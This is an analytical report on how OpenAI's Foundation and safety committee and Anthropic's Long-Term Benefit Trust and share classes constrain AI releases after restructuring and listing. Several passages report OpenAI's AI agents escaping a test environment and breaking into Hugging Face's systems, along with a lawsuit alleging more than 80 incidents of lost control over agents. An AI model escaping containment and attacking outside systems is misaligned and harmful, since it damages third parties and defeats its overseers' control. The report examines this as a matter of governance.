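The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, quoted in Not For Private Gain's (2026) review of OpenAI's first year. He said the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had caused other delays by asking for more data. He recalled no pushback. Hospital monitors seldom had comparable authority.

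The testimony leaves out when the delays happened, how long they lasted and which risks prompted them. The committee's powers date from September 2024, so some of the delays may have come before the restructuring. It is also hard to tell how much OpenAI gave up by delaying. A two-week delay to finish a test would be much weaker evidence of the mission's priority than abandoning a profitable product.

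In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had the committee oversee the investigation, but has not disclosed whether the committee knew of earlier warning signs. The committee's power to halt a release cannot prevent damage that a model does before release. Its wider right to approve actions on safety and security may cover testing inside the company, since the memorandum refers to both development and deployment, but only the contract, which is unpublished, would settle this.

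Not For Private Gain also examined the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year, but by September 2026 it had not updated it since April 2025, so the framework did not cover the restructuring or the committee's power to stop a release. In August the company said it would revise the framework and slow some of its training in the meantime. Slowing training was a real sacrifice, but OpenAI agreed to it only after the July break-in and a preliminary finding that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities.

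Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the division of labour differently from the memorandum. When asked about safety research at the trial, he said the Group "ensures safety" and the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He may have meant only that the Group employs the researchers. But the attorneys general kept the committee at the Foundation because they did not want the Group to have the final say over its own safety.

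### Checking the critics' report card

*OpenAI Report Card* grades the company on its duties under the law and the memorandum, and gives it poor marks for board control and safety. Several of the report card's claims are harsher than the documents support.

| Claim | What the documents show |
|---|---|
| The Foundation added a second charity-only director "at the last minute". | Christiano joined about seven weeks before the year ended. OpenAI took most of the time allowed, but was not late. |
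| OpenAI removed safety from its mission during the restructuring. | Fortune (2026) found that the mission wording in OpenAI's filings no longer mentions safety. The memorandum preserves the purpose in the charity's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain found no public change to the mission since the deal. |
| OpenAI has since dissolved four safety teams. | The report card's own details spread the four closures over about two years, so they cannot all have followed the deal. |
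| The memorandum requires the Foundation to staff the safety committee properly. | The Group must supply what the Foundation reasonably needs. No term requires the committee to have staff. |
| Contracts with companies in which insiders own shares amount to self-dealing. | The memorandum requires a conflict-of-interest policy but does not ban such contracts. OpenAI has not published the policy's details, so outsiders cannot check whether directors followed it. |

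The change of wording still matters somewhat. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar who spoke to Fortune, expects it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety if neither organisation's mission mentions it. The Group's charter partly addresses this concern by giving the mission priority in safety decisions. But directors who consider only a mission that never mentions safety have more room to conclude that humanity benefits from a quick release.

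Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone at the Foundation works full-time on overseeing the Group, although the Foundation had hired people to make grants. It also had no chief executive. The Foundation's board has the final say over which people and services it reasonably needs, so it could have demanded a team of engineers for the committee at the Group's expense. If the committee has no such team, the Foundation's directors probably never insisted on one.

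On the first-year record, OpenAI kept the promises that outsiders can verify, such as the location of its headquarters and the number of charity-only directors. Not For Private Gain marked many of the others "presumed compliant", which means only that no breach has become public. The first annual report on the mission, due around the end of October 2026, should have filled some of these gaps, but OpenAI had not published it when the group wrote in September.

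### California goes to court

Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September 2026 as part of an investigation into the July break-in (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November. His office accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about it (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

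The suit names both the Foundation and the Group. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. He wants the court to order an end to the alleged practices, take any profits from them, and fine each defendant $2,500 for every proven violation. The fines would mean little to OpenAI unless the court counted very many violations, so the order to end the practices matters more.

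OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesman said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

Bonta could have brought these claims against a developer that had never been a charity, so the suit is weak evidence that the memorandum gives officials extra power. Including the Foundation does, however, make the charity answer for what its subsidiary did. The suit also casts doubt on how well voluntary disclosure works. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had told the public about 27 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during tests, but acknowledged more than 80 to investigators. Outsiders do not know whether managers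 raised any of these incidents at their quarterly meetings with Bonta's office.

Other officials have acted without a memorandum. Stan (2026) reported in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* that 42 state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI in June 2026 over how it treats its users, their data and children.

### The planned share offering

In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing but did not set a date (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). By December it expected to list in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). In the meantime, it was trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had lowered both targets since September because investors were less interested than it had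 hoped.

A listing would let the Foundation easily sell shares to fund grants and depend less on OpenAI's success. It would also bring in thousands of shareholders with no attachment to the mission. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the committee's contract will survive the offering. The memorandum already prevents changes to the Class N rights without the Foundation's approval. The committee's contract is less protected, because OpenAI only has to send the attorney general any material amendment promptly, which could be after it is made. A material change to the committee's authority does require advance notice, so whether OpenAI must give notice beforehand depends on whether an amendment counts as such a change.

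The Foundation's warrant adds further pressure because it pays out only after the share price rises tenfold. Not For Private Gain warns that this could give the charity a reason to favour speed when the public would benefit from caution.

### Foundations that control Danish companies

In Denmark, foundations have long controlled large companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28 percent of Novo Nordisk's capital but holds about 77 percent of the votes, because some of its shares carry extra voting rights. The OpenAI Foundation has a similar financial stake and also keeps control through a special class of stock. Novo Nordisk has been publicly traded for decades, which shows that investors will buy shares in a company even when a foundation can outvote them.

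Thomsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, compared foundation-owned Danish companies with companies under other owners. The foundation-owned companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer. This is evidence against the fear that a charity will ruin a business it controls. Part of the difference may be due to selection, because founders tend to leave foundations companies that are already successful. Keeping managers longer may reflect patience or a lack of pressure on them.

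The Danish results are weaker evidence about mission adherence. Many of these foundations exist partly to preserve the company itself, so what is good for the company is usually good for the foundation. OpenAI's mission could require the Group to give up a profitable model for the sake of people who will never be its customers. Survival and debt levels do not show whether a foundation would make that choice.

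In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), Hansmann and Thomsen found that Danish companies owned by foundations performed better financially when the foundations kept more distance from them, for instance through separate boards. This correlation does not prove that separation caused the better results, but it counts somewhat against OpenAI's argument that shared directors help the mission and the business advance together, since in Denmark even the businesses seem to do better with separate boards.

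### OpenAI's terms beside the hospital conditions

The table compares OpenAI's terms with the closest hospital cases and judges each by what happened there.

| Term | Closest hospital case | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Only the mission counts in safety decisions | HCA's promise not to "discontinue" services at Mission Hospital | Vague: no public document settles which decisions it covers |
| The committee can halt a release | Dogwood Health Trust's right to enforce HCA's promises | A strong power that works only if its holder chooses to use it |
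| The Foundation appoints and removes directors | HealthONE's half of the board seats in Denver | Stronger on paper than HealthONE's position, but weakened by shared directors |
| Two directors serve only the charity | Detroit's building projects with deadlines | Countable, dated and apparently kept |
| 21 days' notice of major changes | North Carolina's 30-day notice of charity sales | Time to object or sue, but no power to refuse |
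| No expiry date | Steward's five years of monitoring | A clear improvement |
| Annual report and regular meetings | Yearly attestations by Mission Hospital's chief executive | Weak, because OpenAI supplies the information |
| Money for oversight | Prospect's $80 million in escrow | Missing, apart from the cost of experts who review major changes |

The attorneys general avoided the problem that hurt Massachusetts most, since OpenAI's duties do not expire after a few years. They did less about enforcement. The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach, whereas Prime must pay a community foundation any shortfall in its charity care at St. Francis. If Bonta believed that directors had let profit influence a release, he would have to persuade a court that the decision concerned safety and security, and then show what the directors had been thinking. Such a case could be slow, since HCA and North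 Carolina have spent years in court over the meaning of one word.

Insolvency is unlikely for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but it is possible. Obsolete reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was projected to burn through $115 billion by 2029. If the Group failed, a bankruptcy court could let another developer buy its models and equipment, and the Foundation's Class N shares would then give it control of a company without a business. The memorandum binds OpenAI but would not bind a new owner of the models, whereas the St. Francis conditions bind any new owner of the hospital. The Verity rulings suggest that a court might have removed such a promise anyway.

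The shared boards and the lack of staff would be much easier to fix than the vague definition of safety. The Foundation could appoint more directors who serve only the charity, as it did with Christiano, without asking the Group's investors. It could also give the committee a fixed budget outside the Group's control and a minimum number of full-time engineers. An attorney general could easily check both, and they resemble the promises that hospital buyers usually kept.

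## Anthropic: trustees who elect directors but own nothing

Because Anthropic was never a charity, no attorney general supervises its purpose, and its mission depends on a charter, a trust and the votes of its shareholders. Anthropic has reworded the purpose in its charter once. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the 2021 version committed the company to developing AI for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. The change was probably harmless, but Anthropic could make it without the court permission that a charity would usually have needed.

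### Five classes of shares

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes five classes of common stock. The public could buy only Class A.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
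| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on a few specified matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |

Anthropic's Class N shares have almost no votes, unlike OpenAI's shares of the same name, which give the OpenAI Foundation control.

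Anthropic's board has seven seats. The Trust fills four, and the general vote fills three. Because the Class F share holds a majority of the general vote, the founders choose those three directors, who include the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president. The Trust's four seats are not equally secure, because one carries an additional approval requirement, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

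The founders' extra voting power is the first that Anthropic's leaders have had, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Any four of the seven founders can direct the Class F share (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If a majority cannot agree, the share's votes follow the split among Class A holders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Issuing more stock does not dilute the share's voting power.

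Founders can lose their say by quitting, selling too many shares or being removed for cause, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026). The Class F share disappears if their company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, though Reuters says a founder's successor can count towards the total. The Trust's Class T share has no expiry date.

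### Who the trustees are

The Trust has five seats, four of which were filled when Anthropic listed. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs it, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October.

Trustees hold no financial stake in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and they choose new trustees by majority vote. When it announced Fontaine's appointment, Anthropic said trustees made these choices "in consultation with Anthropic". According to Zinner, the current rule is that trustees must give advance notice to a committee of the company's board. This is weaker than a veto, but it gives the company a chance to object to the people who will oversee it.

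### What can override the Trust

The Trust's designers let a large enough majority of shareholders change it without the trustees' consent. In early October 2026, a pseudonymous writer looked for this power in the charter then in force and did not find it (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). That charter required the Trust's agreement, as well as large majorities of several classes of shareholders, to turn the Class T share into an ordinary one. The writer concluded that the override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not yet published.

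The listing changed who can overrule the Trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the founders can do so if employees join them. The employees presumably vote through their Class E shares, which cover only certain protections. Outside shareholders have less than half of the general vote, so they are unlikely to overrule the Trust without the founders.

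To stop being a public benefit corporation, Anthropic would need its board to propose the change and a majority of the votes to approve it. The Trust elects most of the board and the founders control a majority of the votes, so no one else can change the company's legal form without the founders' or the Trust's cooperation.

### A dispute over a release

Suppose Anthropic has a new model that would earn a lot of money. The trustees think it needs three more months of testing, but all seven founders want to release it now.

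At first the founders prevail. The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they can advise Dario Amodei but cannot give him orders (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026). A Wall Street Journal article, republished in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), described the Trust as able to block important decisions. The charter that loops read gave it the weaker right to advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. Notice gives the Trust time to act through its directors, but an ordinary release to customers might not require notice.

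If the dispute reaches the board and the Trust's four directors vote together, they outvote the other three and the trustees get their delay. But the trustees only choose these directors and can't tell them how to vote. Each director has to balance the mission against shareholders' financial interests, and if one of the four is persuaded by the founders, the founders win four to three.

The Trust could also lose its majority if a seat was empty. Jay Kreps, one of its directors, resigned in May 2026, and the Trust had not replaced him by early October. That left six directors, and the charter let Amodei, as chief executive, break a three-to-three tie. The Trust had held the right to elect four directors since February, but Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, joined only in mid-April. All four seats were therefore full for at most about six weeks between February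 and early October.

If one of its own directors votes to release the model, the Trust can generally replace that director and win the next vote. The Trust may fail to do this if the director holds the seat that needs additional approval. The company could also release the model before the Trust replaces the director.

The founders' 50.1 percent does not help them against a board that has voted for delay. The Class F share has no vote on the Trust's directors, and Delaware law does not let shareholders amend a charter unless the board proposes the change. The founders can overrule the Trust only if they win over enough employees.

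How employees would vote is hard to predict. Those who own shares would gain from an early release, and most of OpenAI's staff backed Altman against his board in 2023. But if Anthropic's researchers had warned about the model, many of their colleagues might side with the trustees. The size of the required majority also matters, because persuading more than half of the staff is much easier than persuading nearly all of them.

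Threatening to resign would be riskier for Anthropic's founders than it was for OpenAI's employees. If five of the seven founders left and nobody succeeded them, the Class F share would lapse after 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The trustees would then have won, but the company would have lost most of its founders, which fits Jesse Fried's criticism that mission guardians can win a confrontation and damage what they were protecting.

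### The case for the Trust

John Morley, a law professor who helped design the Trust, and his co-authors explained the reasoning in 2023 for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Ordinary shareholders usually choose a public benefit corporation's directors, but the Trust gives most of that power to people who gain nothing from a higher share price. Anthropic adds in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this independence should help trustees weigh the public's interests alongside shareholders'.

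The designers phased in the Trust's power to elect directors as time passed and the company raised more money. This made oversight strongest when Anthropic's models were likely to be most capable. It also meant that the Trust could not outvote early investors for several years.

Morley and his colleagues defended the shareholders' override as "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees. It is reasonable to worry that trustees who choose their own successors and have no money at stake could act recklessly, and that without an override perhaps nobody could stop them.

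But an override works just as well against trustees who are right, so its value depends on who can use it. The managers and staff whose decisions the Trust is meant to check now hold that power. Morley's version at least required a large majority of shareholders, many of whom did not work at Anthropic.

### Which criticisms survived the filing

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay written while the Trust's terms were still secret, argued that outsiders could not tell how easily shareholders might take away the Trust's powers. The 2026 filing settled some of the critics' complaints and changed others.

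| Criticism | Position after the filing |
|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps the Trust's terms secret | Answered: the agreements are now public |
| The Trust does not yet elect most of the board | Outdated: it elects four of the seven directors |
| Outside investors could remove the Trust's powers | Largely outdated: the founders hold most general votes, and Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares |
| Others can overrule the trustees | Confirmed in a new form: the founders and employees can do it together |
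| The trustees cannot stop a release themselves | Confirmed: they act mainly through the directors they elect |

The Wall Street Journal was still criticising the secrecy four days before the filing. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic then published the trust and founder agreements among 33 exhibits. It did so as part of listing its shares, three years after creating the Trust. This supports Lévesque's view that a listing gives outsiders new ways to hold an AI developer to account.

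Mowshowitz makes a different criticism, that the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance and not for AI safety. Anthropic says it wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but the four serving at the listing were known for their work in global health, national security, economics and physics. They can hire or consult experts, and judging whether managers are being candid takes general experience too. But a trustee who cannot assess a safety test has to rely on the company's account of it.

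Anthropic offers some evidence that it gives up revenue for its mission. It limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and it says that, to save computing power for research and safety, it chose not to build image and video generators. Managers could have made both decisions without the Trust, so neither is evidence that the Trust influenced them. The second decision may also have been good business for a company short of computing power. Slowing the development of frontier AI would be the largest sacrifice, and Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will do so only if the whole industry does.

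### What public shareholders bought

The listing tested whether investors would accept these terms. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected it to put growing pressure on Anthropic's structure. Investors bought about $81 billion of shares in the public offering at $83 each. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of Class N shares privately. Including the extra shares the underwriters had an option to buy, the total came to nearly $120 billion, of which Anthropic estimates it will keep about $117 billion. The shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November.

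This is strong evidence against the claim that investors will not fund an AI developer unless they control it. Anthropic had warned investors in its filing that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests and lower the value of their shares, and that Class A holders generally could not change the result of any vote "regardless of how they vote". Buyers may have accepted these terms because they thought decisions against their interests would be rare, so the listing does not show how they would react to an expensive one.

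Public shareholders can sell their shares, collect any dividends Anthropic pays, and sue if the company misled them in its filing. They cannot elect a director or accept a takeover bid against the founders' wishes. Their votes would start to matter if the founders were deadlocked or the Class F share lapsed. Anthropic can opt out of some rules on independent directors because Nasdaq treats it as a "controlled company".

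The listing greatly reduced the stake shareholders need to sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit. Delaware's $2 million threshold comes to about 24,000 shares at the offer price.

Contracts can also put pressure on Anthropic to earn money, and the share classes do not limit that pressure. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026. Rijo reports that Google can tie some of its funding to Anthropic's revenue. If the board held back a profitable model, the company could miss a revenue target and lose funding it needed to pay its bills. Zinner notes that even if suppliers have such rights, this does not show that any of them has used those rights to press Anthropic.

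### Promises to give money away

Each of the seven founders has pledged to give 80 percent of their Anthropic shares to charitable causes. They hold about 240 million shares each, so at the offer price the pledges are worth about $16 billion per founder, or roughly $110 billion in all.

The pledges look more like statements of intent than enforceable debts. Reuters mentions no recipient, deadline or penalty in its account of the filing. American courts usually enforce a promise to give only when a particular charity can show that it had a contract or relied on the promise, and a pledge to "charitable causes" in general identifies no charity that could sue. Once a founder has given shares to a charity, the gift is final and the law of charitable assets protects it.

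Founders who gave away their shares would lose money but little power. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98 percent of their shares and keep a say in the Class F vote. Dario Amodei also holds irrevocable proxies that let him vote the Anthropic shares of two charities.

For its own gift, the company went beyond a pledge and put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 percent of its stock, into a Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price, around half the value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI at the end of 2025. But Anthropic can use the fund to support its mission in other ways besides donations. Because Anthropic created the fund voluntarily and not through a conversion, no regulator could restrict it to charity or require independent directors.

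### Compared with a former charity

Anthropic's structure has some protections that OpenAI's lacks. The trustees own no shares, while nearly all of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is in the company it oversees. The Trust is also separate from Anthropic's board, whereas most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of OpenAI's business. Anthropic has published its trust agreement. When critics reviewed the first year of OpenAI's arrangement, OpenAI had not published the contract that gives its safety committee power over releases.

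However, OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release directly, while Anthropic's trustees must act through directors who may disagree with them. In safety decisions, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, whereas Anthropic's directors must balance it against profit.

The larger difference is who can act when directors or trustees neglect the mission. If the OpenAI Foundation's directors neglected its purpose, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could sue them on the public's behalf. Morley and his colleagues wrote that Anthropic's trust agreement can be enforced by the company and by groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. They have the most to lose from a cautious trustee. A state could still sue Anthropic for breaking consumer protection or nuisance law, as California has sued OpenAI, but it could not demand that the trustees do their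 job.

If the founders and employees removed the Trust's powers, they would also owe the public no payment like the one that followed Blue Cross of California's conversion, because the Trust's single share has no claim on Anthropic's profits.
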